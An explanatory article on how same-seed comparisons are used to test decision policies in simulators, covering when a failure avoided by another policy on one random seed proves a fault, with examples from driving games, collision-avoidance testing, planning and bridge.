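# Same-seed comparisons of policies: when a failure on one random seed shows a fault and when it does not

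## What is a same-seed comparison, and what is it meant to show?

A same-seed comparison tests decision-making software in a simulator. A tester runs one *policy*, a rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes, and records whether it fails. The tester then resets the simulator to the same starting point and runs a second policy with the same random numbers. If the first policy crashes and the second doesn't, bad luck seems like a poor explanation for the crash, since both policies apparently had the same luck. The comparison is meant to separate failures that better decisions would have prevented from failures that no decisions could have prevented.

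Same-seed comparisons matter most for policies that nobody wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. The result is often a neural network with no readable rules, so testers have to judge it by its runs. To do that they need a *test oracle*, a procedure that decides whether a test run shows a fault. Testers can check a program that adds numbers by comparing its output with the correct sum, but they have no list of correct answers for a policy that drives a car.

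### A driving example

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) built a small game called Highway, which serves as the example here. The agent drives along a two-lane street and must reach the end without hitting another car. Traffic is fast in the left lane and slow in the right, and the other cars never change lane or speed. The agent can switch to the left or right lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The randomness comes from other cars entering and leaving the road while the agent drives.

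The game is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under chance. It consists of states (here, roughly, the positions and speeds of all the cars), actions, and *transition probabilities*, which give the likelihood of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. A *run* is the sequence of states and actions that follows when a policy drives from some starting state. A *failure condition* specifies the states to avoid, which in Highway are the crashes, and a run fails if it enters one.

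Eniser and colleagues assume that the policy sees the whole state and always takes the same action in the same state. The first assumption is a strong one. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, base their policy-testing tool on a model in which the agent's observation may leave out part of the state, such as a car hidden from a driver by a truck.

### Making a random simulator repeat itself

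A simulator takes its chance events from a pseudorandom number generator, an arithmetic procedure that turns a starting number, the *random seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always yields the same sequence, which makes a fair-looking comparison possible. With the interface that Eniser and colleagues assume, the comparison works as follows.

1. Put the simulator into the starting state s, for instance the car in the right lane behind a slow lorry.
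2. Set the random seed to some number r.
3. Run the first policy until it crashes or reaches the end of the road.
4. Put the simulator back into state s and set the seed to r again.
5. Run the second policy.

Once the tester fixes the seed, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the number of steps so far. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state therefore has exactly one run from state s on seed r, and any crash in that run recurs at the same step when the tester repeats it. An *environment draw* is one outcome of all the chance events in a run, and the seed selects the draw.

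Both resets in step 4 are necessary. In the ManiSkill robotics simulator, the saved environment state holds the positions and velocities of objects but not their textures or the stiffness of the robot's controller (*Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*). When the simulator loads the scene, it uses the seed to set some of what the state omits, such as the shape and texture of objects. Restoring only the state can therefore apply the saved positions and velocities to objects with different shapes or textures.

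Gymnasium's *Env*, the reference page for a widely used simulator interface, states that calling the reset function without a seed returns the environment to a start but does not reset an existing random number generator. The page recommends passing a seed once, right after creating the environment, and never again. This suits training, where the agent should meet fresh situations. But a tester who follows this advice in a same-seed comparison will run the first policy, reset, and run the second policy on the next stretch of the random sequence. The two policies will then meet different traffic, and nothing in the output will reveal the mistake.

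The policy may also make random choices of its own, which the environment's seed does not necessarily control. In a sample program in the Arcade Learning Environment's *C++ Interface*, one call seeds the game, but the agent picks its moves with a separate generator that the call does not affect. Gymnasium likewise has one seed for the environment and another for sampling actions. With language models, the tester may be unable to control the policy's randomness. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how software agents maintain their memory, ran both sides of each comparison on the same seed, but the servers that hosted the models still sampled unpredictably. A rerun therefore reproduced the simulated world but not the individual run, so the study bases no claim on a single run. When the seed does not control the policy's random choices, the same policy may fail on seed r in one run and succeed on it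 in another.

A same-seed comparison gives both policies the same random numbers. Policies that act differently may still face different events, because their actions can change which number is used for which event.

### Other things called a seed

The word "seed" has at least two other uses in this field, and it is easy to mistake a result about one kind of seed for a result about another. A *training seed* governs the randomness of learning, such as the network's initial weights or the order in which the learner meets its experiences. Two training seeds can produce two different policies. The environment seed in a same-seed comparison is used after both policies have been trained, when only the environment is random.

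The distinction is less clear in simulators where agents learn as the simulation runs, because one seed may then control both the learning and the simulation. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studies such simulators. It holds the seed fixed across alternative policies and takes the difference within each seed, which gives a less noisy estimate of the average difference whenever the policies tend to do well or badly on the same seeds. The method is the same, but the aim is more modest, because an average over many seeds can show which policy does better overall without showing that either was at fault on any particular seed.

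The remaining use of "seed" comes from *fuzzing*, the practice of feeding a program randomly altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing engineers call their starting inputs seeds. Eniser and colleagues use a fuzzer that has both these starting inputs and random seeds. It takes a state, applies a few random actions, and adds the resulting state to a pool if it is far enough from the states already there. The states in the pool are seeds in the fuzzing sense. When the oracle later examines one of them, the fuzzer chooses a random seed for the environment, which determines what the traffic does next. The same starting state can therefore be run with many different random seeds. From here on, "seed" means the environment seed unless the text says otherwise.

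### Failure probability, and why a crash is not yet a fault

Write F(π, s, r) = 1 if policy π fails when it starts from state s on seed r, and 0 if it succeeds. The *failure probability* P(π, s) is the average of F over all environment draws, or in plain words the share of draws on which the policy fails from that state. Write P\*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any policy can reach from s. The competitors for this minimum are policies in the sense above, which choose on the basis of the current state and do not know what traffic is coming. Eniser and colleagues then define a bug, here called a *fault*, as a state s for which

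P(π, s) > P\*(s).

Suppose a policy starting on a crowded stretch of road crashes on 30 of every 100 draws, and the best possible driver would also crash on 30. The policy has no fault there, despite its high crash rate. Suppose also that on an emptier stretch the policy crashes on 3 draws in 100 and the best possible driver on 1. Those extra crashes show a fault, even though the policy crashes a tenth as often there as on the crowded stretch. The fault is measured by how far the policy's crash rate exceeds the lowest possible rate, and a record of crashes does not show what that lowest rate is.

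The probability P(π, s) that policy π fails from starting state s is hard to estimate when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that random testing can be prohibitively inefficient for finding catastrophic failures, and proposes training a predictor that estimates the chance of failure from the initial conditions. Because this predictor estimates only P(π, s), it can lead a tester to dangerous starting states, but it does not show whether the danger comes from the policy or the state.

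This matters more when more of the failures are unavoidable, and the share can be large. Eniser and colleagues also tested a policy for LunarLander, a standard game in which a spacecraft must touch down on its legs. The policy was well trained, with an average reward of 175 out of a possible 200. They searched for a way to avoid failure from the test states where the policy had failed, and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so an oracle that called every crash a fault would have been wrong at least half the time.

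That simple oracle is still in use. In a lander experiment of their own, Gross and colleagues varied the initial push on the spacecraft and counted a fault whenever it crashed or flew out of view. Random testing suggested that the policy was especially unsafe when the push went downwards and to the right. This may be a weakness of the policy. It may also just be a nasty push, and the count of crashes does not separate the two. (The half-unavoidable figure does not carry over, since the two teams tested different policies from different starting conditions.)

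### Searching for failures without asking whether they were avoidable

Much earlier work on testing did not address whether failures were avoidable. *Adaptive stress testing* is the clearest example because it searches over seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding the most likely way for a system to fail. Its simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each time step, the simulator receives a seed, uses it to draw a random disturbance such as a gust of wind or a move by another pilot, and advances. It then returns how likely that disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how near the run came to one.

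A search algorithm learns which seeds to give the simulator. Its reward includes a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty that grows with the miss distance if it does not. At every step, the algorithm also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood. These logarithms add up over the run, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total. The algorithm outputs a list of seeds, one per time step, and anyone with the simulator can replay the failure from that list.

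Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found 18 that ended in a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was reacting to the warning. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, began to climb, and the system changed its advice too late.

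The search was not built to determine whether the warning system was at fault. Lee and colleagues recognized that a failure can be nobody's fault, as when an oncoming car swerves into one's lane at the last moment, so they made the search prefer likely failures to unlikely ones. That is a sensible way to choose which failures engineers should examine first, but how likely a failure is doesn't show whether the policy could have avoided it. Some common traffic situations leave the policy no way to avoid failure, while it may miss an easy way out of a rare one.

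Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures, such as a pedestrian who walks into a car that has already stopped. To fix this, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules covering safe distances and proper braking. They changed the search so that a collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the time steps. In their crosswalk simulation, the car was not to blame for most of the collisions found by the original search. In the collisions found by the new search, the car had always behaved improperly at some point, and in most cases for over a quarter of the run.

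However, most domains have no rulebook, and even where there is one, whether a policy broke a rule is a different question from whether it could have avoided the failure. A car can break a rule before a crash that no driver could have avoided, or follow every rule and miss a way to avoid the crash.

Lee and colleagues had also described something closer to a same-seed comparison. The differential version of their method runs two copies of the simulator on the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and rewards the search when the tested system fails and the baseline does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. Their stated aim was to find where the tested system is weaker than the baseline, for example after a software update. But a baseline that avoids the failure also suggests that the failure was not inevitable, which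 is the more relevant point here.

### The demand for a better alternative

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition on that idea. If a failure was unavoidable, they argue, the policy is not to blame, and a situation counts as a bug only if some alternative policy does better in it. They give each policy a value V(π, s) in each state, write V\*(s) for the best value that any policy can achieve there, and call s a bug if the two differ. When testing for failures without chance, the value is 1 if the run avoids failure and 0 if it does not. A bug then requires that the policy under test scores 0 and that another policy scores 1. Steinmetz and colleagues note that earlier work had used only the first of these requirements. When outcomes depend on chance, the natural value is the probability of avoiding failure, and the gap V\*(s) − V(π, s) becomes P(π,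 s) − P\*(s), the same excess as before.

The definition attaches the bug to a starting state rather than to a single decision, so the first action from a buggy state may be good. Steinmetz and colleagues defend this choice with a small example. From each of two neighbouring states, an agent can either step straight to the goal or cross to the other state. Crossing once does no harm, because the goal is still one step away, so for each state there is a successful policy that crosses there. But a policy that crosses in both states moves back and forth forever. It fails where another policy would have succeeded, even though no single decision is wrong.

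Confirming a bug in this sense is difficult because it requires knowing something about the best possible policy, and testers mostly use learned policies on problems where nobody can compute that. Steinmetz and colleagues tried to make confirmation easier by using the optimistic and pessimistic estimates found in planning programs. They found that optimistic estimates do not help by themselves, and that the approach amounts to finding a better solution than the policy did. A tester therefore needs a second policy that demonstrably does better from the same state. In a same-seed comparison, this is the *comparison policy*.

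In the planning problems on which Steinmetz and colleagues ran their experiments, actions have no random effects. Each policy therefore has only one possible run from each state, and a single better run by another policy proves a fault. In Highway, the environment is random, so a comparison policy that survives a run has survived only one draw of the environment, while a fault is defined by the average over all draws. Eniser and colleagues use a separate term, *seed-bug*, for a run that fails on a seed where some other policy would have succeeded, and they treat it as a practical stand-in for a fault. This leaves open whether another policy's survival on the same seed establishes a fault or only suggests one.

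## When does a failure that another policy avoids prove a fault?

A fault depends on everything the environment might do: policy π has one at state s if P(π, s) > P\*(s). A seed-bug depends on a single draw. In symbols, the run of π from s on seed r is a seed-bug if

F(π, s, r) = 1, and F(π′, s, r) = 0 for some policy π′.

To show a fault, a tester needs a single policy π′ that fails less often than π over all draws together, whereas a seed-bug requires only a policy that survives seed r, even if it crashes on every other seed. The tester may also use a different π′ for each failing run. A policy can therefore produce a seed-bug every time it fails and still have no fault, as when an agent must guess a fair coin toss.

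Eniser and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions that cause a failure on one seed may help on others, so they call the seed-bug a "pragmatical proxy" for the fault. Enişer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (2025), keeps both definitions and the caveat. The proxy's advantage is speed, since a single run gives the answer on a fixed seed, whereas the team used 50 runs to estimate each failure probability.

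### The four outcomes of a paired run

Policy A is the policy under test, policy B is the comparison policy, and both are run from state s on every seed. Each seed falls into one cell of this table, where the letters stand for shares of all seeds.

| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A survives** | u | b |
| **A fails** | a | c |

A fails in the bottom row, so P(A, s) = a + c. B fails in the right-hand column, so P(B, s) = b + c. Subtracting one from the other gives

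P(A, s) − P(B, s) = a − b.

Seeds on which both policies fail cancel out. The identity depends only on which policy failed on which seeds, so it holds for any simulator, even one in which the same seed gives A and B different traffic.

The best achievable policy fails no more often than B does, so A's excess over the minimum, P(A, s) − P\*(s), is at least a − b. A therefore has a fault if a is larger than b, and may have one even if it isn't, because a third policy may fail less often than both.

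Suppose the tester has found one discordant seed, on which A fails and B survives. That shows that a is above zero, but not how large b is. In a toy simulator with only 100 seeds, if A alone fails on the other 99, the gap is 100 percentage points against A. If B alone fails on those 99, the gap is 98 points in A's favour. The one discordant seed is compatible with both cases, so it determines neither the size of the gap nor which policy fails more often.

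Testing practice makes this worse. Testers usually start from a run in which A failed and then try B on the same seed, so they see only the bottom row of the table. They can find seeds on which A alone fails or both fail, but none on which B alone fails. Suppose A fails on 10 of the 100 seeds, and B succeeds on those 10 but fails on 40 of the others. A tester who looks only at A's failures will see B succeed every time, although B fails four times as often as A across all 100 seeds.

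Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works with the same table in experiments on people. If half of users click on the old version of a web page and half click on the new one, the change may have affected nobody. It may also have won over half of the users and put off the other half. When a researcher knows only the two averages, the share of people harmed can lie anywhere between two limits. Translated into the terms used here, the share a lies between

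max(0, P(A, s) − P(B, s)) and min(P(A, s), 1 − P(B, s)).

If A and B each fail on 30% of seeds, the share of seeds on which A fails and B does not can be anything from 0 to 30%. At 30%, B succeeds on every seed on which A fails, but the two policies are still equally good.

Kallus can only give limits because nobody can observe the same person under both treatments. A tester with a simulator can run both policies and count a directly. But that count, unlike the two failure probabilities, depends partly on how the simulator assigns its random numbers. The tester can therefore learn little about the policies from a large a without also knowing b.

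### Environments without chance

Without random effects, as in the planning problems of Steinmetz and colleagues, one run of each policy can prove a fault. If A fails from s and B survives, they do so on every seed, so P(A, s) = 1 and P(B, s) = 0. Therefore P\*(s) = 0, and A's fault is as large as possible.

BipedalWalker, another game that Eniser and colleagues used, meets this condition. A two-legged robot has to cross rough ground without falling. The shape of the ground and the initial forces in the robot's joints are random, but the robot's movements have no random effects. Once the tester restores the ground and the forces as part of the starting state, the seed makes no further difference.

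*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) relies on the same condition in classical planning, where actions have no random effects. It compares a learned policy with other policies produced during its training, and if any of these does better from some state, the learned policy has a bug there. It also combines policies by switching between them during a run. This is harmless in classical planning because a sequence of actions that works once will always work. In a random environment, a tester could choose when to switch after seeing how the traffic moved, and the combined run would then depend on information that no policy has while driving.

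Fixing the seed removes chance from the two runs being compared, but that isn't enough to satisfy this condition, because a fault is still defined by an average over draws that the tester didn't select.

### A comparison policy that never does worse

If B never fails on a seed where A survives, then b = 0 and the gap equals a. One seed on which only A fails is then enough to make the gap positive, so A has a fault, although one seed doesn't show how large the fault is.

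A tester cannot establish that b = 0 by sampling, short of running every seed, but sometimes the construction of B guarantees it. Suppose that A drives straight into a stationary barrier whenever it reaches a certain state x, and that B copies A everywhere except in x, where it brakes. On any seed that A survives, A never reaches x, so B takes the same actions with the same random numbers and survives too. If the tester then finds one seed on which A hits the barrier and B survives, A has a fault.

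The argument holds for any B that acts differently from A only in states from which A is certain to fail. It does not hold if A only tends to crash after x, because B's braking may then cause a collision on a seed where A would have got past. In that case the tester again has to weigh a against b.

Eniser and colleagues use a seed-by-seed condition of this kind to compare two starting states. They call state t a *relaxation* of state s if, for every policy starting from s, there is a policy starting from t that survives on every seed where the first one survives. In Highway, removing a car ahead of the agent has this effect, because the agent can make the same moves as before and still avoid a crash. The lowest achievable failure probability from t is then no higher than from s. So if π fails more often from the easier state t, it must have a fault there:

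P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t).

The result for a single seed is weaker. If π survives from s on seed r but crashes from t on the same seed, the definition guarantees that some policy would have survived from t, so the crash is a seed-bug. But that policy's overall record from t is only guaranteed to match π's record from s, and π's own record from t may be better.

### A policy that is safe whatever happens

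Suppose B cannot fail from s, whatever the environment does. Then P(B, s) = 0, so P\*(s) = 0 as well. If A fails from s on any seed, then P(A, s) is above zero, so A has a fault. The tester needs a proof that B avoids failure under every outcome, but doesn't need to run B on that seed.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, built a testing method on such proofs. They leave out the transition probabilities and work with a list of the possible results of each action. A policy then gets a worst-case score W(π, s), which follows three rules:

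- W(π, s) = 1 if s is a failure state.
- W(π, s) = 0 if s is a goal state, where the run ends.
- Otherwise, W(π, s) is the highest score among all the states that may follow when π acts in s.

A score of 1 means that some sequence of results leads the policy into failure. A state is *safe* if at least one policy scores 0 there, and *unsafe* if none does. Jain and colleagues call it a bug when π scores 1 in a safe state, because another policy could have ruled the failure out. Their example is a car that accelerates towards a wall. If another object may hit the car whatever the car does, the state is unsafe and they don't blame the policy.

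*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) compares the problem to a game against an opponent who picks the result of every action. A state is safe if the agent has a strategy that no opponent can beat.

If every listed result has some chance of happening, a policy scores 0 exactly when its failure probability is 0. An avoidable failure in the worst-case sense is therefore always a fault in the sense of Eniser and colleagues, but the reverse does not hold. On the emptier stretch of road in the earlier example, even the best possible driver sometimes crashes, so the state is unsafe and the worst-case method finds no bug, although the policy crashes three times as often as it should.

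The worst-case method also treats a one-in-a-million chance of failure the same as a certain failure. This can matter for learned policies, which people usually train to balance safety against reaching a goal. Jain and colleagues accept that their test ignores the goal and checks only safety. The test may therefore label a policy buggy for taking a tiny risk to make progress, and whether to repair that policy is a separate decision.

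### Finding the decision that went wrong

The worst-case framework can also identify individual faulty decisions. Jain and colleagues use the word "fault" only for a safe state paired with the policy's action there, when at least one possible result of that action is an unsafe state. We call this a *faulty decision* to keep the terms apart.

Every failing run that starts in a safe state contains at least one faulty decision. Failure states are unsafe, so at some step the run must move from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the two-state example from Steinmetz and colleagues, no single decision was wrong, but the policy failed because it never reached the goal. Here the policy only has to stay out of failure states, so endless circling counts as safe rather than as a failure.

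A run may contain several faulty decisions. After the first, the agent may reach a safe state by luck and later take another unnecessary risk.

Jain and colleagues also measure how much of the policy would have to change. They allow the alternative policy to depart from the tested one at most k times in any run (they call this limit r, but this report uses r for the seed). If k = 1 is enough, the tested policy needed to change at most one decision per run to stay safe. Finding a safe policy under such a limit always proves that the failure was avoidable, but not finding one does not prove that it was unavoidable. For example, the only safe course may be to keep circling in a way that the tested policy would not, which takes a new departure on every lap.

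A search algorithm called TarjanSafe decides whether a state is safe. It tries an action and checks every possible result, and if any is unsafe, it goes back and tries another action. It accepts a loop as safe if no result leads out of it into danger. For a complete failing run, the algorithm works backwards from the failure and reuses what it has already proved.

The team tested this on 13 groups of problems, including sliding-tile puzzles, pole balancing and a truck that must not drive off either end of a line. Where they trained new neural networks, they picked the best-performing unsafe policy. They then steered the random results towards failure to collect failing runs. Deciding whether a state was safe almost always took a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe found at least one faulty decision in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always just one. Limiting the search to one or two departures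 was no faster at confirming avoidable failures and confirmed far fewer of them.

The 86% is much higher than the LunarLander result would suggest, since at least half of the failures there were unavoidable. The two experiments used different tasks and different ways of finding failures, so neither figure is a general rate. The remaining 14% of failures were not necessarily unavoidable, because a search that runs out of time or memory also reports no faulty decision.

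TarjanSafe can also be slow. Schmalz and Jain constructed a family of problems in which the number of paths doubles with every layer, and TarjanSafe has to follow them all. With 20 layers, there are only 42 states but over a million paths. Their algorithm, iPI, starts with some policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes it only where a state turns out to be unsafe. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. The two algorithms performed about equally well on the earlier benchmarks, but iPI scaled exponentially better on safe states in a version of Flappy Bird, where a bird has to dodge obstacles indefinitely.

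Both algorithms need a model that lists every possible result of every action, whereas Eniser and colleagues need only a simulator, which returns one result at a time. A tester who has only a simulator cannot use this condition. With a model, the tester may also be able to verify a particular policy. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann verify neural network policies in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* by checking a simplified version of the system that includes everything the policy could encounter. They extend the technique to account for how probable each result is, not only which results are possible. A policy proved safe in this way could serve as B.

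### Why surviving one seed does not make a state safe

B's run on seed r shows only that B *can* survive from s, that is, P(B, s) < 1. It does not prove that s was safe and that A lost that safety, because a safe state requires a policy that survives every possible sequence of results. If an action has two possible results at each of 20 steps, a policy faces more than a million possible sequences, and one seed shows one of them. In the terms of Schmalz and Jain's game, B has beaten an opponent who fixed all the moves in advance, and the opponent could have chosen different moves.

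Comparing against more policies doesn't necessarily prove a fault. Suppose B survives seed 1 and a third policy survives seed 2. Then neither failure was inevitable on its seed, but there may be no single policy that survives both, and the agent has to choose a policy without knowing which seed it will get.

### Faults that the chosen seed misses

The opposite error is to conclude that a policy has no fault because it passed. On the emptier stretch of road, the policy has a fault but still passes on 97 of every 100 seeds. A seed-bug requires a failing run, so even a perfect seed-bug oracle would find none on those 97 seeds. The fault can also stay hidden when the policy fails, if no policy could have avoided failure on that seed.

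Eniser and colleagues could measure this error in Highway because the game is small enough to compute exactly which states have faults and which runs are seed-bugs. In 24 hours of testing, a perfect oracle for faults flagged an average of 588.7 states over eight repetitions. A perfect oracle for seed-bugs, which examined each state on only one seed, flagged an average of 79.8. Even if all of those states had faults, testing one seed per state found fewer than one in seven of the faults that the first oracle flagged. The team attributes the difference to states where the policy has a fault but survived the seed the fuzzer chose.

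The gap was much smaller in LunarLander, where the team could not compute exact answers and had to compare its practical oracles. The oracle that estimated failure probabilities found only slightly more faults than the one that used a single seed. The main source of chance during a LunarLander run is the varying force of the engines. One possible explanation is that this variation affects the outcome less than the arrival of another car does in Highway, so a faulty policy tends to fail on most seeds.

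## Why can a sound decision fail on a seed that a worse one survives?

A car approaches a point where the road splits into two lanes separated by a barrier, and the driver must commit to one. A truck then blocks the left lane on 10% of environment draws, the right lane on 30%, and neither lane on the other 60%. A car in the blocked lane crashes, and nothing else can go wrong.

The driver has no information about the truck when choosing, so a policy can only pick a lane. Always going left fails on 10% of draws, and always going right fails on 30%. No policy can have a lower failure probability than 10%, so always going left has no fault.

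In a same-seed comparison, every failure of "always left", the best possible policy, is a seed-bug, because the truck is in the left lane whenever it crashes and "always right" survives on that seed. Every failure of "always right" is also a seed-bug, because the left lane is clear whenever the truck is in the right one. The comparison therefore gives the same result for the best policy as for one that crashes three times as often.

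### What the driver could see

If the driver can instead see the truck before the split, a policy of going left unless the truck is there never crashes, so the lowest achievable failure probability drops to zero. "Always left" still crashes on the same 10% of draws, but now it has a fault of 10 percentage points. On any given seed, the truck, the driver's action and the crash are the same as before. The policy is now at fault because the driver has information, when deciding, that a better policy would use.

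Information matters here only if it would change the decision. Suppose a road sign lights up when there is a truck ahead but doesn't show which lane it is in. The sign lights up on 40% of draws, and when it does, the truck is in the left lane a quarter of the time and in the right lane otherwise. Left is the better choice when the sign is lit, and both lanes are safe when it isn't, so "always left" still has no fault. *TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language-model agents that learn from experience, gives a general condition. Knowing a hidden fact improves the best achievable result if the same observation can occur with different facts that call for different actions. If two such facts are equally likely and need opposite actions, an agent that can't tell them apart succeeds at most half the time.

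Sometimes the driver can get information at a price. Suppose the driver can stop at the split and look down both lanes, but another car hits the stopped car on 3% of draws. Looking first and then taking a clear lane fails on 3% of draws, so going left without looking is now a fault of 7 points. If stopping led to a crash on 15% of draws, the driver would do better not to look. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AquaMend*, derive a similar threshold for a robot that suspects one of its beliefs is wrong, such as which cup is least full. Under their simplifying assumptions, checking the belief is better than immediately undoing the work based on it if

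cost of checking < probability that the belief is still right × cost of undoing the work.

The definition of a fault can also mislead when a policy sees only part of the state. Suppose the simulator places the truck out of the driver's sight before the run starts, so that its position is part of the starting state. From the state with the truck on the left, going right always works, so P\*(s) = 0 and "always left" appears to have a fault, even though the driver knows no more than in the original example. Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the policy sees the whole state. Without that assumption, a tester should average over all the starting states that look the same to the driver and compare only policies that act the same way in all of them.

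### Choosing the alternative after the draw

The definition of a seed-bug makes this error easy because it requires only that *some* policy succeed on seed r. The tester can choose that policy after learning what happens on r. In the two-lane example, the tester picks "always right" for the seeds with a truck on the left and "always left" for the seeds with a truck on the right. A driver would have to know in advance where the truck would be to make the same choices. A *clairvoyant policy* is an imaginary policy that acts as if it had this knowledge.

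Let m(s, r) be the best result that any policy achieves from state s on seed r: 0 if at least one policy survives, and 1 if they all fail. Let C(s) be the average of m(s, r) over all draws, which is the clairvoyant policy's failure rate. No policy can beat the best result on a seed, so for every policy π and every seed r,

m(s, r) ≤ F(π, s, r).

Averaging both sides over the draws gives C(s) ≤ P(π, s). This holds for every policy, including the best one, so

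C(s) ≤ P\*(s).

The average of the best result on each seed is at least as good as the average result of the best single policy. The difference, P\*(s) − C(s), is the *clairvoyant gap*. In the two-lane example it is 10 points, because the clairvoyant driver never crashes. Decision analysts call this gap the value of perfect information, which is how much the expected result would improve if the decision-maker could learn the outcome of chance before choosing.

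The gap also explains what a count of seed-bugs measures. A run is a seed-bug exactly when F(π, s, r) = 1 and m(s, r) = 0. The share of draws that produce a seed-bug is therefore P(π, s) − C(s), which splits into two parts:

P(π, s) − C(s) = [P(π, s) − P\*(s)] + [P\*(s) − C(s)].

The first bracket is the size of the fault and the second is the clairvoyant gap.

| Policy | Draws with a seed-bug | Size of fault | Clairvoyant gap |
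|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Always right | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |

Pei and colleagues similarly split an agent's shortfall into a part that better decisions could remove and a part that remains until the agent knows more about its environment.

Since the gap is never negative, the fault can't be larger than the share of draws with a seed-bug. If a policy produces seed-bugs on only 1% of draws, its fault is at most 1 percentage point. A tester who tries only a few comparison policies may miss some seed-bugs, and then the measured share is too low to serve as a limit. A high share of seed-bugs doesn't establish a fault unless the tester also knows something about the gap.

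When runs are scored numerically instead of as pass or fail, a sound choice can even lose most of the comparisons. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind. The table shows how long the trip takes.

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
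| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

Route 2 is far better on average, yet it loses the same-seed comparison on 51% of draws. This can't happen when runs only pass or fail, because the difference between two policies' failure probabilities then equals the difference between the shares of seeds that each policy alone fails. With scores, counting wins gives a loss by 1 the same weight as a win by 99. A sailor who knew the draw in advance would average 25.99, only about 0.5 better than route 2, even though route 2 so often looks like the wrong choice afterwards.

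### Planning as if the future were known

Researchers in planning met the same problem when they tried to use clairvoyant policies to make decisions. *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization* (Chong, Givan and Chang, 2000) considers controllers that schedule traffic in communication networks without knowing what will arrive next. It uses a method called *hindsight optimisation*.

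1. Use a model of the traffic to generate many possible futures.
2. For each action available now, and for each future, find the best result that a controller could get after that action if it knew the whole future.
3. Average these results over the futures, separately for each action.
4. Take the action with the best average.

Chong and colleagues recognized that the estimates are too optimistic. By the inequality above, the average for a state is always at least as good as the result any real controller can expect from that state.

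Optimism alone doesn't make hindsight optimisation choose badly. At the split in the two-lane road, it averages over the truck's positions before comparing the lanes. There are no later decisions for foresight to improve, so it estimates failure rates of 10% for left and 30% for right and correctly picks left.

The planner goes wrong one decision earlier. Suppose an exit before the split leads to a side road where 5% of draws end in a crash. The best policy takes the exit, since staying on the main road carries at least a 10% risk. But in every future the planner generates, at least one lane of the main road is clear, and the planner assumes the car will take a clear lane. It therefore estimates a 0% failure rate for staying and 5% for leaving, so the car stays. At the split, the planner must choose one lane for all the futures at once, and its best choice fails on 10% of draws.

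Using a seed-bug oracle to judge the driver who took the exit leads to the same mistake. That driver follows the best policy, but on every draw where the driver crashes, some policy that stays on the main road survives, so the oracle counts all of the best policy's failures as seed-bugs.

*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applies hindsight optimisation to general planning problems with random effects. Fixing all the random results in advance leaves a planning problem without chance, which existing planners can often solve quickly. The resulting system outperformed several others on many problems. The paper also gives conditions under which the method is guaranteed to be effective at reaching a goal, and examples where it goes wrong.

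### Bridge with the cards face up

Bridge programs have the same weakness, and it has been studied most thoroughly in bridge. The declarer plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table, but cannot see the other two hands. *Double-dummy* analysis finds the best play as if all four hands were visible. In *perfect information Monte Carlo sampling*, a program deals the hidden cards at random many times, solves each deal double-dummy, and plays the card with the best average result.

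Suppose the declarer has two ways to make a contract. The first works on 80% of the possible deals. The second works on only half of them, because the declarer must guess which opponent holds a certain queen and has no evidence either way. But the double-dummy solver has access to all four hands in each sampled deal, so it always plays for the queen correctly. The program therefore rates the second way at 100% and chooses it over the first.

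This error is called *strategy fusion*. The analysis combines several strategies, one for each deal, into a single strategy that no player could follow, because the player can't tell the deals apart. Frank and Basin (1996) argued in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* that sampling more deals wouldn't solve the problem. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what a clairvoyant player would achieve. They traced the weakness of such programs to two separate problems, strategy fusion and *non-locality*. Non-locality arises, as *MAPLE* (2026) explains, because the search ignores what the opponents know. Traffic that doesn't choose its moves according to what it knows can't cause non-locality, so strategy fusion is the problem that matters for same-seed comparisons.

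The error can be severe. *A theoretical and empirical investigation of search in imperfect information games* (Frank and Basin, 2001) found that even for very simple game trees, the chance that sampling finds an optimal strategy quickly approaches zero as the tree grows. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank and colleagues, 1998) tested programs on a large set of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66% of them, while a method designed to handle hidden information solved over 95% and revealed five errors in the expert book that supplied the problems.

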